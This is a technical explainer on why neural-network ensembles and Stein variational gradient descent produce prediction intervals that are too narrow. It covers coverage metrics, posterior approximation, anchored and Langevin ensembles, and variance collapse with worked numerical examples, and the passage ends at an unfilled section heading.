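# Why neural network ensembles and particle-based variational inference give prediction intervals that are too narrow, and what regularisation can do

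## Prediction intervals, ensembles and approximate posteriors

In regression, a model predicts a number from an input, such as the strength of a concrete mix from its ingredients. A neural network trained in the ordinary way returns a single number with no indication of how far off it might be. A prediction interval adds this information by giving a lower and an upper bound, with a stated probability, often 95%, that the true value will fall between them.

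A common way to get prediction intervals is to train several networks on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. These intervals tend to miss more true values than they should. Futami, Iwata and colleagues (2022), in *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference*, found this even for networks trained jointly, as interacting "particles", to approximate a Bayesian posterior (the distribution over network weights given the data and some prior assumptions). Researchers disagree about the cause, partly because they disagree about what the interval should contain.

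### Coverage, width and likelihood

Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, give the example of a machine that a model expects to fail in 60 days. That number alone may not be enough to schedule a repair, but an interval of 45 to 65 days with 99% probability is. They take it as self-evident that an interval should be as narrow as possible while still capturing the stated share of targets, which leads to two measures, coverage and width. Coverage, or PICP (prediction interval coverage probability), is the share of test targets inside their intervals. Width, or MPIW (mean prediction interval width), is the average distance between the two bounds. *Prediction Intervals* (2020) also gives a normalised form, which divides the mean width by the range of the targets so that widths for house prices and wine scores can be compared. A normalised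 width of 1 means that the average interval is as wide as the full range of the targets.

Suppose a model forecasts failure dates for 20 machines whose actual lifetimes span 100 days, and its errors are typically seven or eight days. Here are three ways to put a 95% interval around the same forecasts:

| Interval | Targets inside | Coverage | Width | RMSE (days) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
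| forecast ± 4 days | 8 of 20 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 7.7 | 8.75 |
| forecast ± 15 days | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 7.7 | 3.46 |
| forecast ± 50 days | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7.7 | 4.20 |

The ±4-day interval looks precise but misses the lifetimes of 12 of the 20 machines. The ±50-day interval covers all 20, but it is as wide as the whole range of lifetimes, so the maintenance crew learns almost nothing from it. Papers report coverage and width together because the ±50-day interval would look better on coverage alone, and the ±4-day interval on width alone.

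RMSE, the root mean squared error, is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and target. It depends only on the forecasts, so it is the same in all three rows. Log-likelihood takes both the forecast and its stated uncertainty into account: it is the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the value that actually occurred. Papers usually report its negative, where lower is better. For a Gaussian forecast with mean μ and variance σ², the negative log-likelihood of a target y is

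½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term grows as the forecast becomes vaguer, and the second grows when the error is large compared with the stated σ. In the table, σ is the interval's half-width divided by 1.96, which assumes that each interval is the middle 95% of a Gaussian. The penalty for overconfidence is far larger here than the penalty for excess caution, because the second term has σ² in its denominator and grows quickly as σ shrinks.

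### Noise and epistemic uncertainty

The usual starting point, which Pearce and colleagues assemble from earlier work, is that a target equals a true function of the input plus noise, y = f(x) + ε. The noise, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is the variation of y around f(x). It may come from an inherently random process or from minor influences that the inputs leave out. For example, two machines of the same make in the same service still fail on different days, and more records of the same kind will not remove that variation. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about f itself. It is large where training data are sparse, and more data reduce it.

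Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between noise and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either depending on the model and the inputs. For example, if nobody records the temperature of a machine's bearings, its effect on lifetime is noise, but a network can learn that effect once a sensor records the temperature.

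Uncertainty about f also has several sources. The network may be unable to represent f, the training sample may be unrepresentative, or many different weight settings may fit the sample about equally well. Pearce and colleagues note that neural network researchers generally ignore the first source, on the grounds that a large enough network can approximate almost any function. If this assumption fails, networks with the same architecture can all make the same error, and their disagreement will not reveal it.

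Separating noise from epistemic uncertainty matters for decisions such as where to take new measurements. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, trained a network on 750 points in three clusters, with noise that varied with the input. The network's epistemic uncertainty peaked in the gaps between clusters, where new measurements would help most, but its total uncertainty did not single out those gaps.

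### Deep ensembles and their spread

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2017) introduced the method that most of this literature starts from and that Gillis and Trappenberg still treat as the gold standard. The method independently trains M networks of the same architecture, five by default, and averages their predictions. Each network, or member of the ensemble, starts from its own random weights and sees the whole training set in its own random order.

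Older ensemble methods, such as bagging, trained each member on a different random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made results worse. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training points. Neural networks also have many local optima, so random initialisation and random ordering of the data were enough to give good results.

Each member m has two outputs: a prediction fₘ(x) and an estimate of the noise variance, v²ₘ(x). Training minimises the negative log-likelihood given above, because squared error, the more common choice, gives a network no way to learn the noise. At prediction time the ensemble is a mixture of M Gaussians with equal weights. To read off an interval, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with one Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. The law of total variance gives that variance:

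predictive variance = average of the v²ₘ(x) + V(x)

V(x) = (1/M) Σₘ (fₘ(x) − f̄(x))²

Here f̄(x) is the mean of the members' predictions. The spread, V, is the variance of those predictions and the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose five ensemble members predict that a machine will fail after 57, 59, 60, 61 and 63 days. The mean is 60 and the squared deviations are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9, so the variance between members is 20/5 = 4, a standard deviation of 2 days. If the members estimate the noise variance as 50, 53, 55, 57 and 60, the average is 55. The predictive variance is then 55 + 4 = 59, almost all of it from noise, which gives a standard deviation of about 7.7 days.

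### Two intervals for two questions

The spread alone gives a 95% interval of 60 ± 1.96 × 2, or about 56 to 64 days, for the true function's value at this input. Statisticians call this a confidence interval. Spread and noise together give a 95% interval of 60 ± 1.96 × 7.7, or about 45 to 75 days, for the next observation. Only this second interval is a prediction interval in the strict sense. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, derive a separate variance for each purpose and point out that someone who wants to infer the underlying function needs the epistemic part to be accurate on its own.

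Much confusion comes from testing the short interval, which reflects only uncertainty about f, against recorded failure dates, which also contain noise. Even if the members' variance of 4 described the uncertainty about f perfectly, and the noise variance were 55, the short interval would contain only about 39% of new observations. Low coverage in this test is therefore not evidence that the members disagree too little.

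Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks with squared error to predict the year of a song's release and built intervals from the spread of the predictions alone. The 80% intervals contained only 20% of the test songs. When the networks also learned the noise variance, the intervals' coverage was close to the stated level. On the Boston housing data, the spread of five squared-error networks gave a negative log-likelihood of 17.28, and that of ten gave 10.61. A single network with a learned variance scored 2.55, and five of them scored 2.41. The squared-error ensembles' predictions were slightly more accurate, with an RMSE of 3.09 for five members against 3.28 for the five with learned variance. Five squared-error networks probably had a worse likelihood than ten because, at some inputs, five predictions agree almost exactly, which makes the predicted variance close to zero.

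Adding the noise does not always close the gap. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) made the same comparison for biomass estimates. Intervals of one standard deviation either side of the prediction should contain about 68% of targets. They contained 41.8% with disagreement alone and 71.4% with learned noise. When each error is divided by its predicted standard deviation, the results should have a standard deviation of 1, but it was 10.26 with disagreement alone and still 1.76 with learned noise. Coverage at one level can therefore be close to its target while some errors are very large relative to the predicted standard deviation.

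Both kinds of band remain in use. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) reports the mean prediction of ten networks plus or minus two standard deviations across the networks. Its targets come from a simulator and have no measurement error, so omitting a noise term is easier to defend than it would be for failure dates. *Retrainable physics-integrated neural differentiable modeling of sintering across material systems* (2026) draws bands of three standard deviations from five networks and states that they describe disagreement between the networks and have no prescribed coverage.

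If the members do not learn a variance, one can be estimated afterwards. *Onsager-Machlup Posterior Transport for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2026) takes the variance of the residuals on the training data, subtracts the average spread, and adds the remainder to the spread at every test input. This takes little computation, but it assumes the noise is the same at every input, and the residuals will be too small if the network has overfitted its training data.

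### The posterior over weights

Nothing so far says how large the spread ought to be. Bayesian inference offers a standard. It begins with a prior p(w), a distribution over the network's weights w before any data arrive, and updates it with the likelihood p(D | w), the probability of the training data D under those weights. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

If two weight settings start out equally probable and one of them makes the data three times as likely as the other, their posterior probabilities stand at three to one. The posterior does not choose a winner. To predict y at a new input x, it averages over every setting in proportion to its probability:

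p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, describe this predictive average as equivalent to an ensemble of infinitely many networks. The law of total variance still applies, with averages over the posterior replacing averages over M members. The spread of the infinite ensemble is the epistemic uncertainty. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates and this spread shrinks, but the noise remains.

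The denominator in Bayes' rule, the evidence p(D), is an integral over all possible weight settings. Nobody can compute this integral for a neural network of practical size, so the posterior has to be approximated.

### Variational inference

Variational inference picks a family of manageable distributions q(w) and searches it for the one closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

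KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ln q(w) − ln p(w)]

E_q is the average over weights drawn from q. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The order of the distributions matters, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. For a fair coin q and a coin p that lands heads 90% of the time, KL(q ‖ p) is 0.51 and KL(p ‖ q) is 0.37. The divergence can also be infinite, as *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) notes. This happens, for example, when q gives positive probability to outcomes that p rules out.

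Putting Bayes' rule into the divergence between q and the posterior gives

KL(q ‖ posterior) = −E_q[ln p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ prior) + ln p(D)

The intractable ln p(D) is the same for every q, so it doesn't affect the search, which only has to minimise the sum of a data term and a KL term. The data term is the average loss of the networks that q contains, and it is lower when their weights fit the data. The KL term keeps q close to the prior. Many papers flip the sign and maximise the result, which they call the "evidence lower bound", or ELBO. The average of the networks' losses is not the same as the loss of their averaged prediction, and one explanation for narrow intervals depends on this difference.

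*Variational Inference: A Review for Statisticians* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) notes that variational inference generally underestimates the variance of the posterior, and attributes this to the objective. The method minimises a divergence that is averaged over the approximation, q. This divergence is large when q puts weight where the posterior has almost none, but plausible regions that q leaves out add little to it. A q that is too narrow therefore often scores better than one that is too broad.

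Deep ensembles were introduced as an explicitly non-Bayesian alternative to these methods, but whether they are non-Bayesian is still debated. Hoffmann and Elster recover the ensemble's formulas by replacing the posterior with a Dirac mixture, which puts equal point masses on the M trained weight settings, and they call this approximation crude. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, prove that the ensemble's average is an exact Bayesian average if the prior is learned from the data and can take any shape. The resulting prior is also a set of point masses, so this exactness does not guarantee that the spread has a sensible size. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, treat ensembles and variational methods as cases of one optimisation over probability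 distributions, and use it to derive new ensembles whose members interact during training.

Particle variational inference also lets the members interact. It moves M networks, or particles, through weight space together, pulling them towards weights that fit the data while pushing them away from each other, and uses the resulting set to approximate the posterior. The best-known form is Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD). According to *Stein Kernelized Molecular Dynamics for Active Learning of Interatomic Potentials* (2026), the distribution of SVGD's particles converges to the posterior under suitable conditions as the number of particles and the training time go to infinity. Futami and colleagues, however, used 20 particles in their regression experiments.

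## The view that a few exact points cannot stand for a posterior

One explanation for narrow intervals is the approximation itself. The posterior over a network's weights is continuous, so it gives some probability to every neighbourhood of plausible weights. An ensemble, or a set of particles, replaces it with a few exact weight settings. On this view, these are too small a sample and leave out everything between them. The variational objective contains a term that should push the points apart, but that term breaks down when the approximation, q, consists of exact points.

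### An infinite divergence

With M trained weight settings w₁ to w_M, the Dirac mixture is

q(w) = (1/M) Σₘ δ(w − wₘ)

The Dirac delta, δ(w − wₘ), is a distribution from which every draw equals wₘ. A draw from q is therefore one of the M trained networks, each with probability 1/M, so averaging over q is the same as averaging over the networks.

The KL term of the variational objective splits into two parts:

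KL(q ‖ prior) = −H(q) − E_q[ln p(w)]

H(q) = −E_q[ln q(w)] is the entropy of q, which grows as q spreads out. It enters with a minus sign, so a broader q gets a better score. The other part favours weights that are probable under the prior. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, it is the penalty on large weights known as weight decay.

The divergence is infinite for a Dirac mixture because the mixture gives each of its M values a probability of 1/M, while a Gaussian prior gives any single exact value a probability of zero. *Variational Inference with Mixtures of Isotropic Gaussians* (Petit-Talamon, Lambert and Korba, 2025) includes this case in its definition of the divergence.

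As a Gaussian q narrows to a point, its divergence from the prior grows without limit. For one weight with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and q centred on 0 with standard deviation s, the divergence is ½(s² − 1) − ln s. This is 1.8 for s = 0.1, 4.1 for s = 0.01 and 6.4 for s = 0.001. Each further tenfold narrowing adds about 2.3 per weight, or about 1,400 for a small network with 601 weights.

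An objective that is infinite for every set of members cannot guide training, since it takes the same value whether the members coincide or lie far apart. Estimating the entropy from the members does not easily solve this, because estimators of entropy from a finite sample are biased, as Milios, Michiardi and Filippone (2020) point out in *A Variational View on Bootstrap Ensembles as Bayesian Inference*.

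Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, gets round the infinity by making the prior discrete as well. A computer stores each weight with a fixed number of bits, so the prior can put a positive probability π(w) on every weight setting that the computer can represent. The divergence then becomes finite:

KL(q ‖ prior) = −ln M − (1/M) Σₘ ln π(wₘ)

The remaining entropy is ln M, which does not depend on where the members are, as long as no two have the same weights. If five members coincide exactly, the entropy drops from ln 5, about 1.6, to zero. But it returns to 1.6 as soon as they all differ in the last stored digit of one weight, so the entropy term does not push them any further apart.

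Futami, Iwata and colleagues (2021), in *Loss function based second-order Jensen inequality*, use the same discrete prior. Both papers note that the resulting divergence is not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot use it, and both replace the discrete prior with an ordinary continuous one when they train networks. In practice, the divergence then contributes only weight decay, so both papers add a separate term to encourage disagreement.

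### Where the members end up

Masegosa proves that, without such a term, M copies of one network minimise the objective. The objective is a sum of M identical functions, each depending on only one member, so all M functions have the same minimum. That minimum is the MAP (maximum a posteriori) setting, the highest peak of the posterior.

Suppose the posterior for a single weight is a Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. Gradient descent from −10, 0 and 8 ends at 3 each time, so the ensemble's standard deviation is zero instead of 0.5, and adding more members would not change that. Masegosa's experiments make use of this by starting all members with the same weights and training them on the same batches of data. Without the added term, the members would have remained identical throughout.

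Ordinary ensembles keep some spread because neural networks have many optima. Wild and colleagues show that if the loss has countably many local minima, the probability that a member ends up at a given minimum is the share of random initialisations from which gradient descent leads there. This probability does not depend on the posterior probability of the region around the minimum.

The spread between optima can therefore be too small or too large. For example, one optimum might predict a machine failure after 50 days and another after 70. If 95% of starting points lead to the first, the variance across a very large ensemble is 0.95 × 0.05 × 20² = 19, while a posterior that divides its probability equally between the two has a variance of 100. If instead the starting points divide equally and the posterior puts 95% of its probability on the first optimum, the ensemble's variance is 100 and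 the posterior's is 19. The ensemble always leaves out the posterior's width around each optimum, because every member stops at the optimum it reaches.

### How much the number of members explains

The members' positions are one possible fault and their number is another. To isolate the number, suppose that training placed the members perfectly, so that their predictions at some input were M independent draws from a Gaussian posterior with variance τ². The average value of the spread would then be

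E[V] = τ² (M − 1)/M

V is too small on average because it measures deviations from the members' own mean, which always lies closer to the members than the posterior's true mean does. The shortfall is 20% for five members and 5% for twenty.

An interval suffers twice more. Its centre, f̄, is itself an estimate, and V varies a good deal from one small ensemble to the next. The Student-t distribution accounts for both. Let f* be a fresh draw from the posterior, which is how the true function's value would behave if the model and prior were right. The difference f* − f̄ has variance τ²(1 + 1/M), and the ratio

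t = (f* − f̄) / √(V (M + 1)/(M − 1))

follows a Student-t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. The usual interval, f̄ ± 1.96√V, contains f* whenever

|t| < 1.96 √((M − 1)/(M + 1))

For five members the limit is 1.60, and a Student-t variable with four degrees of freedom stays within ±1.60 about 82% of the time. For twenty members the limit is 1.86, the variable has nineteen degrees of freedom, and the coverage is about 92%.

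| Members | Average V as a share of the true variance | Coverage of f̄ ± 1.96√V | Multiplier that would give 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 82% | 3.40 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 89% | 2.50 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 92% | 2.20 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 94% | 2.05 |

Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes the average shortfall, but it raises coverage only to 85% for five members. The rest of the gap comes from the randomness of V and f̄, and the wider multiplier in the last column closes it.

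Sample size is thus a problem for the five-member ensembles that are the default in much of this literature. With the 20 particles that Futami and colleagues used in 2022, it lowers coverage by only about three percentage points, so it explains little of the narrowness. The effect is even smaller when the interval includes noise. In the earlier machine example, correcting the spread from 4 to 5 raises the predictive variance only from 59 to 60.

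The calculation also shows that twenty exact points can represent a posterior tolerably well if they are draws from it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method that researchers use as a reference for small networks, also returns a finite list of exact weight settings. Its points scatter around each peak in proportion to the posterior, whereas ordinary training collects points at the top.

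In a 2021 paper, Futami and colleagues fitted 50 small networks at a time to a one-dimensional regression problem and compared several methods with HMC. The uncertainty was too small when the networks trained independently, and also under SVGD, the particle method in which repulsion acts on the weights. They reported no such shortfall for f-SVGD, where the repulsion acts on predictions. Masegosa's objective, which rewards variance in the members' predicted probabilities, produced a spread that they considered too large. All of these approximations were Dirac mixtures with 50 points, so their form cannot explain the differences between them.

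Hoffmann and Elster varied the number of networks in the ensemble. In a simulation with two inputs and 600 training points, adding networks did not further increase how often the interval contained the true function. Their results on measured data were less uniform. Going from five networks to ten raised the share of test targets inside the spread-only interval from 24.8% to 28.4% on data about chemicals' toxicity to aquatic life, and from 75.8% to 87.1% on data about yacht hull resistance.

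### Giving each member a width

To include the width of the posterior around each optimum, Hoffmann and Elster replace each point mass with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with variance γₘ in every direction. They train the ensemble in the usual way, then choose the γₘ by maximising the evidence lower bound, which the Gaussians make finite. The entropy term increases with γₘ, but the data term limits how large γₘ can be, because weights too far from the optimum fit the data badly.

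They make only the last layer's weights random, which lets them solve for γₘ with a formula instead of a search. The mean prediction stays as it was, and the epistemic variance gains a term:

V(x) + (1/M) Σₘ γₘ ‖Jₘ(x)‖²

Jₘ(x) is the gradient of member m's prediction with respect to its random weights, and measures how much the prediction changes when those weights change. For a linear last layer, it is the vector of outputs from the previous layer. If γₘ is 0.02 for every member and the squares of those outputs add up to 150, the extra term is 3. In the machine example, this would raise the epistemic variance from 4 to 7 and the total variance from 59 to 62.

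Hoffmann and Elster tested the repair on a fourth-degree polynomial with added noise, using ten networks and 200 training points. The plain ensemble's 95% interval contained the true function at fewer than 60% of test inputs. An interval based on ten independent posterior draws would have contained it at about 89%, so the small number of networks can explain only a small part of the shortfall. With the extra width, the interval contained the function everywhere, which they concede is somewhat conservative. In the simulation with two inputs, the widened intervals covered the function more than 80% of the time in almost every setting. The widened interval from a single network covered it about 70% of the time, whereas a single plain network has no spread from which to form an interval.

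On measured data nobody knows the true function, so the authors could only count noisy targets. With five members:

| Data | Spread-only interval, plain | Spread-only interval, widened | Interval with noise, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquatic toxicity (437 training examples) | 24.8% | 42.2% | 95.4% |
| Yacht hulls (246) | 75.8% | 82.3% | 98.4% |
| Blog feedback (52,397) | 41.0% | 41.6% | 96.8% |
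| Song release year (463,715) | 20.4% | 20.5% | 95.2% |

The repair did not change the right-hand column, which is the one that matters for prediction intervals. The intervals with noise already contained at least 95% of targets. The extra width mattered only for inferring the function itself, and only on the two small data sets. The theory predicts this, since the γₘ shrink towards zero as data accumulate.

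Using the same variance in every direction can understate the posterior's uncertainty. Suppose the posterior around an optimum has variance 1 along one direction and 0.01 across it. The round Gaussian that minimises the KL divergence has the harmonic mean of the two as its variance, 2/(1/1 + 1/0.01), or about 0.02. It fits the narrow direction but misses nearly all of the uncertainty along the long one. So even a member with a width can be far too narrow, unless other members lie along the same ridge.

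Petit-Talamon and colleagues approximate the posterior with an equal mixture of M round Gaussians, training their centres and widths together. Each gradient step depends on the density of the whole mixture, so the components interact. Each component needs only one more number than a plain ensemble member, its width, whereas a full covariance matrix would need roughly the square of the number of weights. They also extend an earlier bound to show that, if the posterior is itself an infinite mixture of such Gaussians, the smallest achievable divergence falls at least as fast as ln(M)/M, up to a constant.

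On a two-dimensional target made of five Gaussians, they tried 1, 5, 10 and 20 components and got the lowest divergence with 20. They also trained networks on the Boston housing data and on images of handwritten digits, where RMSE and accuracy were of the same order as with other methods. Neither measure shows whether the learned widths improve prediction intervals. Stein mixture inference, a related method, gives each particle in SVGD a width.

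### Anchoring each member to a prior draw

Another remedy keeps the exact points and changes where they land. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, give every member its own version of weight decay. Ordinary weight decay pulls all members towards zero. In an anchored ensemble, member m draws a random weight setting aₘ from the prior before training begins, and the penalty pulls it towards that setting:

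lossₘ = (1/N) Σₙ (yₙ − fₘ(xₙ))² + (1/N) Σᵢ (v²/Aᵢ)(wₘᵢ − aₘᵢ)²

N is the number of training examples, v² is the noise variance and Aᵢ is the prior variance of weight i. All members end up near the same value for a weight that the data determine. If the data barely constrain a weight, each member's value stays close to its own anchor, and the members differ about as much as draws from the prior do.

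The single-peaked case, in which a plain ensemble has no spread at all, shows how well this works. Take one weight with prior variance A. Suppose that the data alone would give a Gaussian with mean m and variance B. The posterior variance is C = 1/(1/A + 1/B), and a member with anchor a settles at

w = C (m/B + a/A)

The members differ only in a. If a has variance A, the variance of w across members is C²/A, which is C/A times the correct value, C. Since data make the posterior narrower than the prior, C/A is below 1 and the spread is too small. With A = 1 and B = 1/3, the posterior variance is 1/4 but the members' variance is 1/16, so their standard deviation is half what it should be.

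Pearce and colleagues prove more generally that, for any number of weights with a Gaussian prior and likelihood, the members have the right mean but the variance of each weight is generally too small. For two weights, they also prove that the correlation between the weights is generally too strong. Anchors with variance A + A²/B, which is 4 in the example, would give the exact posterior, but setting them requires knowing B in advance, which is infeasible for a neural network.

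They also identify two conditions under which ordinary anchors are exact:

- The training data do not depend on the weight, although new predictions may. Then C equals A, and the members keep the full variance of the prior.
- Every independent direction in weight space is either fully determined by the data or not determined at all. An example is a pair of weights that affect the data only through their sum, when the data fix that sum precisely. The posterior is then a thin line, and the anchored members spread along it correctly.

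Both follow from a single rule. If the posterior variance in some direction is a fraction λ of the prior variance, anchoring gives a fraction λ². The two are equal when λ is 0 or 1, and the missing variance, λ − λ², is greatest at λ = ½, where the data have halved the variance. Pearce and colleagues argue that large networks come close to both conditions, because many weights compensate for one another and some have no effect on the training data. They use this to explain why their ensembles' predictions looked very similar to those of exact Bayesian methods on small problems. In their experiments, anchoring had an advantage over standard ensembling and was competitive with variational methods.

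Milios and colleagues recover the missing variance by perturbing the data too. Each member gets its own anchor and its own copy of the training targets with fresh noise added. In the one-weight example, the noisy targets contribute a variance of C²/B = 3/16 and the anchors C²/A = 1/16, which add up to the correct 1/4. For linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the distribution of the members is exactly the posterior.

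No such proof exists for neural networks. Milios and colleagues instead derive conditions under which each training step moves the ensemble members closer to the posterior. These conditions suggest that training does no harm in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. They also compared ensembles of four-layer networks with Monte Carlo dropout, which produces spread by randomly switching off units at prediction time. The ensembles had better negative log-likelihood on five of nine regression data sets but were clearly worse on others, such as Boston housing (3.60 against 2.44).

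### Ensembles as optimisation without a regulariser

The objective that Wild and colleagues minimise, over all probability distributions Q on the weights, is

L(Q) = E_Q[loss(w)] + λ D(Q, P)

P is a reference distribution such as the prior, D is some measure of how far Q is from P, and λ (not the λ used above) sets the weight on D. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, D is the KL divergence and λ = 1, the minimiser is the Bayesian posterior. If λ = 0, nothing connects the members or holds them near P, and gradient descent on the objective trains a deep ensemble, with each member descending separately from its own random start.

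This treatment also avoids the infinite divergence, because Wild and colleagues never compute the entropy of a finite set of points. Instead, they add random noise to every step of each member's training, which has the same effect as the entropy term. Each member then keeps moving around an optimum instead of settling there, and after unlimited training it is a draw from the posterior. They call this a deep Langevin ensemble. A second version, the deep repulsive Langevin ensemble, adds a force that pushes members apart. They prove that it too reaches the minimiser of its own objective as the number of members and the training time go to infinity.

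With 300 members and a single weight, the Langevin and repulsive ensembles reproduced their target distributions and the plain ensemble did not. This advantage disappeared on real data. Across eight standard regression data sets, the plain ensemble had the best negative log-likelihood on three, the Langevin ensemble on three and the repulsive ensemble on two. The gaps were often large. On the protein data the plain ensemble scored 11.22 and the Langevin ensemble 43.20, while on wine quality the repulsive ensemble scored 7.13 and the plain ensemble 14.65. All of these scores are poor compared with those of the ensembles of Milios and colleagues, which reached about 2 on protein and 0.9 on wine. The set-ups differ, but the gap suggests that some fault common to all three methods mattered more than the choice of regulariser.

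Wild and colleagues argue that no method won because there were so few members relative to the number of optima. They illustrate this with a one-dimensional loss that has 2,000 equally good minima and 20 members that start from the same places under each method. Sixteen of the 20 ended up alone in a minimum, and their final positions hardly differed between methods. Noise moved each member within its own valley but not into another, and the repulsive force had little effect on members that were already far apart.

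## The view that the forces between particles are too weak

Ordinary ensemble training does nothing to keep the members apart. Particle variational inference adds a repulsion between them, which is meant to scatter the particles like draws from the posterior. A 95% interval built from twenty such draws would have about 92% coverage, so the small number of particles alone does not explain the much narrower intervals that real particle methods give. The repulsion may be responsible, because it weakens as the number of weights grows and can push weights apart without changing the predictions.

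### One step of SVGD

SVGD moves each particle wᵢ by a small step in the direction

φ(wᵢ) = (1/M) Σⱼ [ k(wⱼ, wᵢ) ∇ ln p(wⱼ | D) + ∇ⱼ k(wⱼ, wᵢ) ]

Here ∇ ln p(wⱼ | D) is the direction in which the log posterior rises fastest from particle j, and ∇ⱼ is the gradient with respect to wⱼ. The kernel, k, measures how close two particles are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2h)

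It equals 1 when two particles coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. The bandwidth, h, sets how quickly it falls.

The first term in the brackets is the attraction, which pulls particle i towards higher posterior probability. It averages the log-posterior gradients at all the particles, with more weight on those near particle i. The second term is the repulsion. For the Gaussian kernel, it equals k(wⱼ, wᵢ)(wᵢ − wⱼ)/h, which pushes particle i directly away from particle j.

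Suppose the posterior for a single weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and two particles sit at 1 and 2. The gradient of the log posterior at w is −w, so the two gradients are −1 and −2. With h = 1, the kernel between the particles is exp(−½), or about 0.61. A step of size 0.1 then works out as follows:

| Particle | Attraction | Repulsion | Total | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
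| at 1 | ½(−1 − 0.61 × 2) = −1.11 | ½ × 0.61 × (1 − 2) = −0.30 | −1.41 | 0.86 |
| at 2 | ½(−2 − 0.61 × 1) = −1.30 | ½ × 0.61 × (2 − 1) = +0.30 | −1.00 | 1.90 |

Both particles move towards 0, and the gap between them widens from 1 to 1.04. Attraction alone would have narrowed it to 0.98. After many steps the particles settle at about −0.74 and 0.74, where the two forces cancel. Their variance is 0.55, close to the 0.5 that two independent draws would have on average.

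### From infinitely many particles to twenty

The theory behind SVGD treats the particles as a continuous distribution, so the sum in the update becomes an average over that distribution. Each small step then reduces the KL divergence from the posterior. Zhuo, Liu and colleagues explain in *Message Passing Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2018) that, with a suitable kernel, the particles stop moving only when their distribution equals the posterior.

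A finite set of particles can stop moving without resembling the posterior. A single particle has nothing to repel it, so it climbs to the nearest peak, as in ordinary training. Zhuo and colleagues also point out that any number of particles placed exactly on the highest peak would stay there, because the gradient is zero at the peak and particles at the same point do not repel each other.

The particles can also miss whole regions of the posterior. In *Annealed Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2021), D'Angelo and Fortuin ran SVGD on a one-dimensional mixture of five Gaussians. All the particles ended in the component nearest their starting point, whatever the bandwidth.

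### Variance collapse

Even when the posterior has a single peak, the particles bunch too tightly around it if there are many weights. Researchers call this variance collapse. Zhuo and colleagues trace it to a limit on the repulsion. For any bandwidth, the largest component of the push between two particles is at most

(2/e) × (largest difference in any one weight) / (squared distance)

If two particles differ by 1 in each of d weights, the squared distance is d and the limit is 0.74/d, which is 0.74 for one weight and 0.0074 for 100. For a Gaussian cloud of particles, Zhuo and colleagues prove that a bound on the total repulsion falls roughly as 1/√d.

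They tested SVGD with 50, 100 and 200 particles on a Gaussian with variance 1 in every dimension. This has since become the standard test for collapse. The particles started with a variance of 25. As the number of dimensions increased, the repulsion at the start of the run shrank, while the attraction hardly changed. The particles ended up with the right mean but too small a variance, and the shortfall grew with the number of dimensions.

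Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Characterizing the High-dimensional Bias of Kernel-based Particle Inference Algorithms*, worked out the size of the shortfall for this target. When there are fewer particles than dimensions and both numbers are large, the variance settles at

M / ((e − 1)d) ≈ 0.58 M/d

instead of 1. The derivation assumes that the particles end up about equally far from the mean and only weakly correlated. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Variance Collapse of SVGD in High Dimensions*, also derive the variance exactly under an assumption of this kind.

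A simpler calculation gives the same figure. If the M particles are at equal distances from one another around the mean, and the kernel between any two of them is c, then the attraction on a particle at x is −(1 − c)x/M and the repulsion is cx/h, where h is the bandwidth. These cancel when h = Mc/(1 − c). Ba and colleagues set h to d times the particles' variance, where d is the number of dimensions. This makes c about 1/e, so h is about 0.58M. This fixes d times the variance for a given number of particles, so the variance in each dimension falls as d increases.

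| Particles | 250 dimensions | 601 dimensions | 10,100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.047 | 0.019 | 0.0012 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.048 | 0.0029 |
| 200 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.012 |

With 20 particles and 601 dimensions, the particles' standard deviation is about 14% of the correct value. A 95% interval built from it would contain the true value about 21% of the time. These figures do not apply exactly to a network, because its posterior is not a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, but they show that 20 particles are far too few.

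### Weak repulsion or faulty attraction

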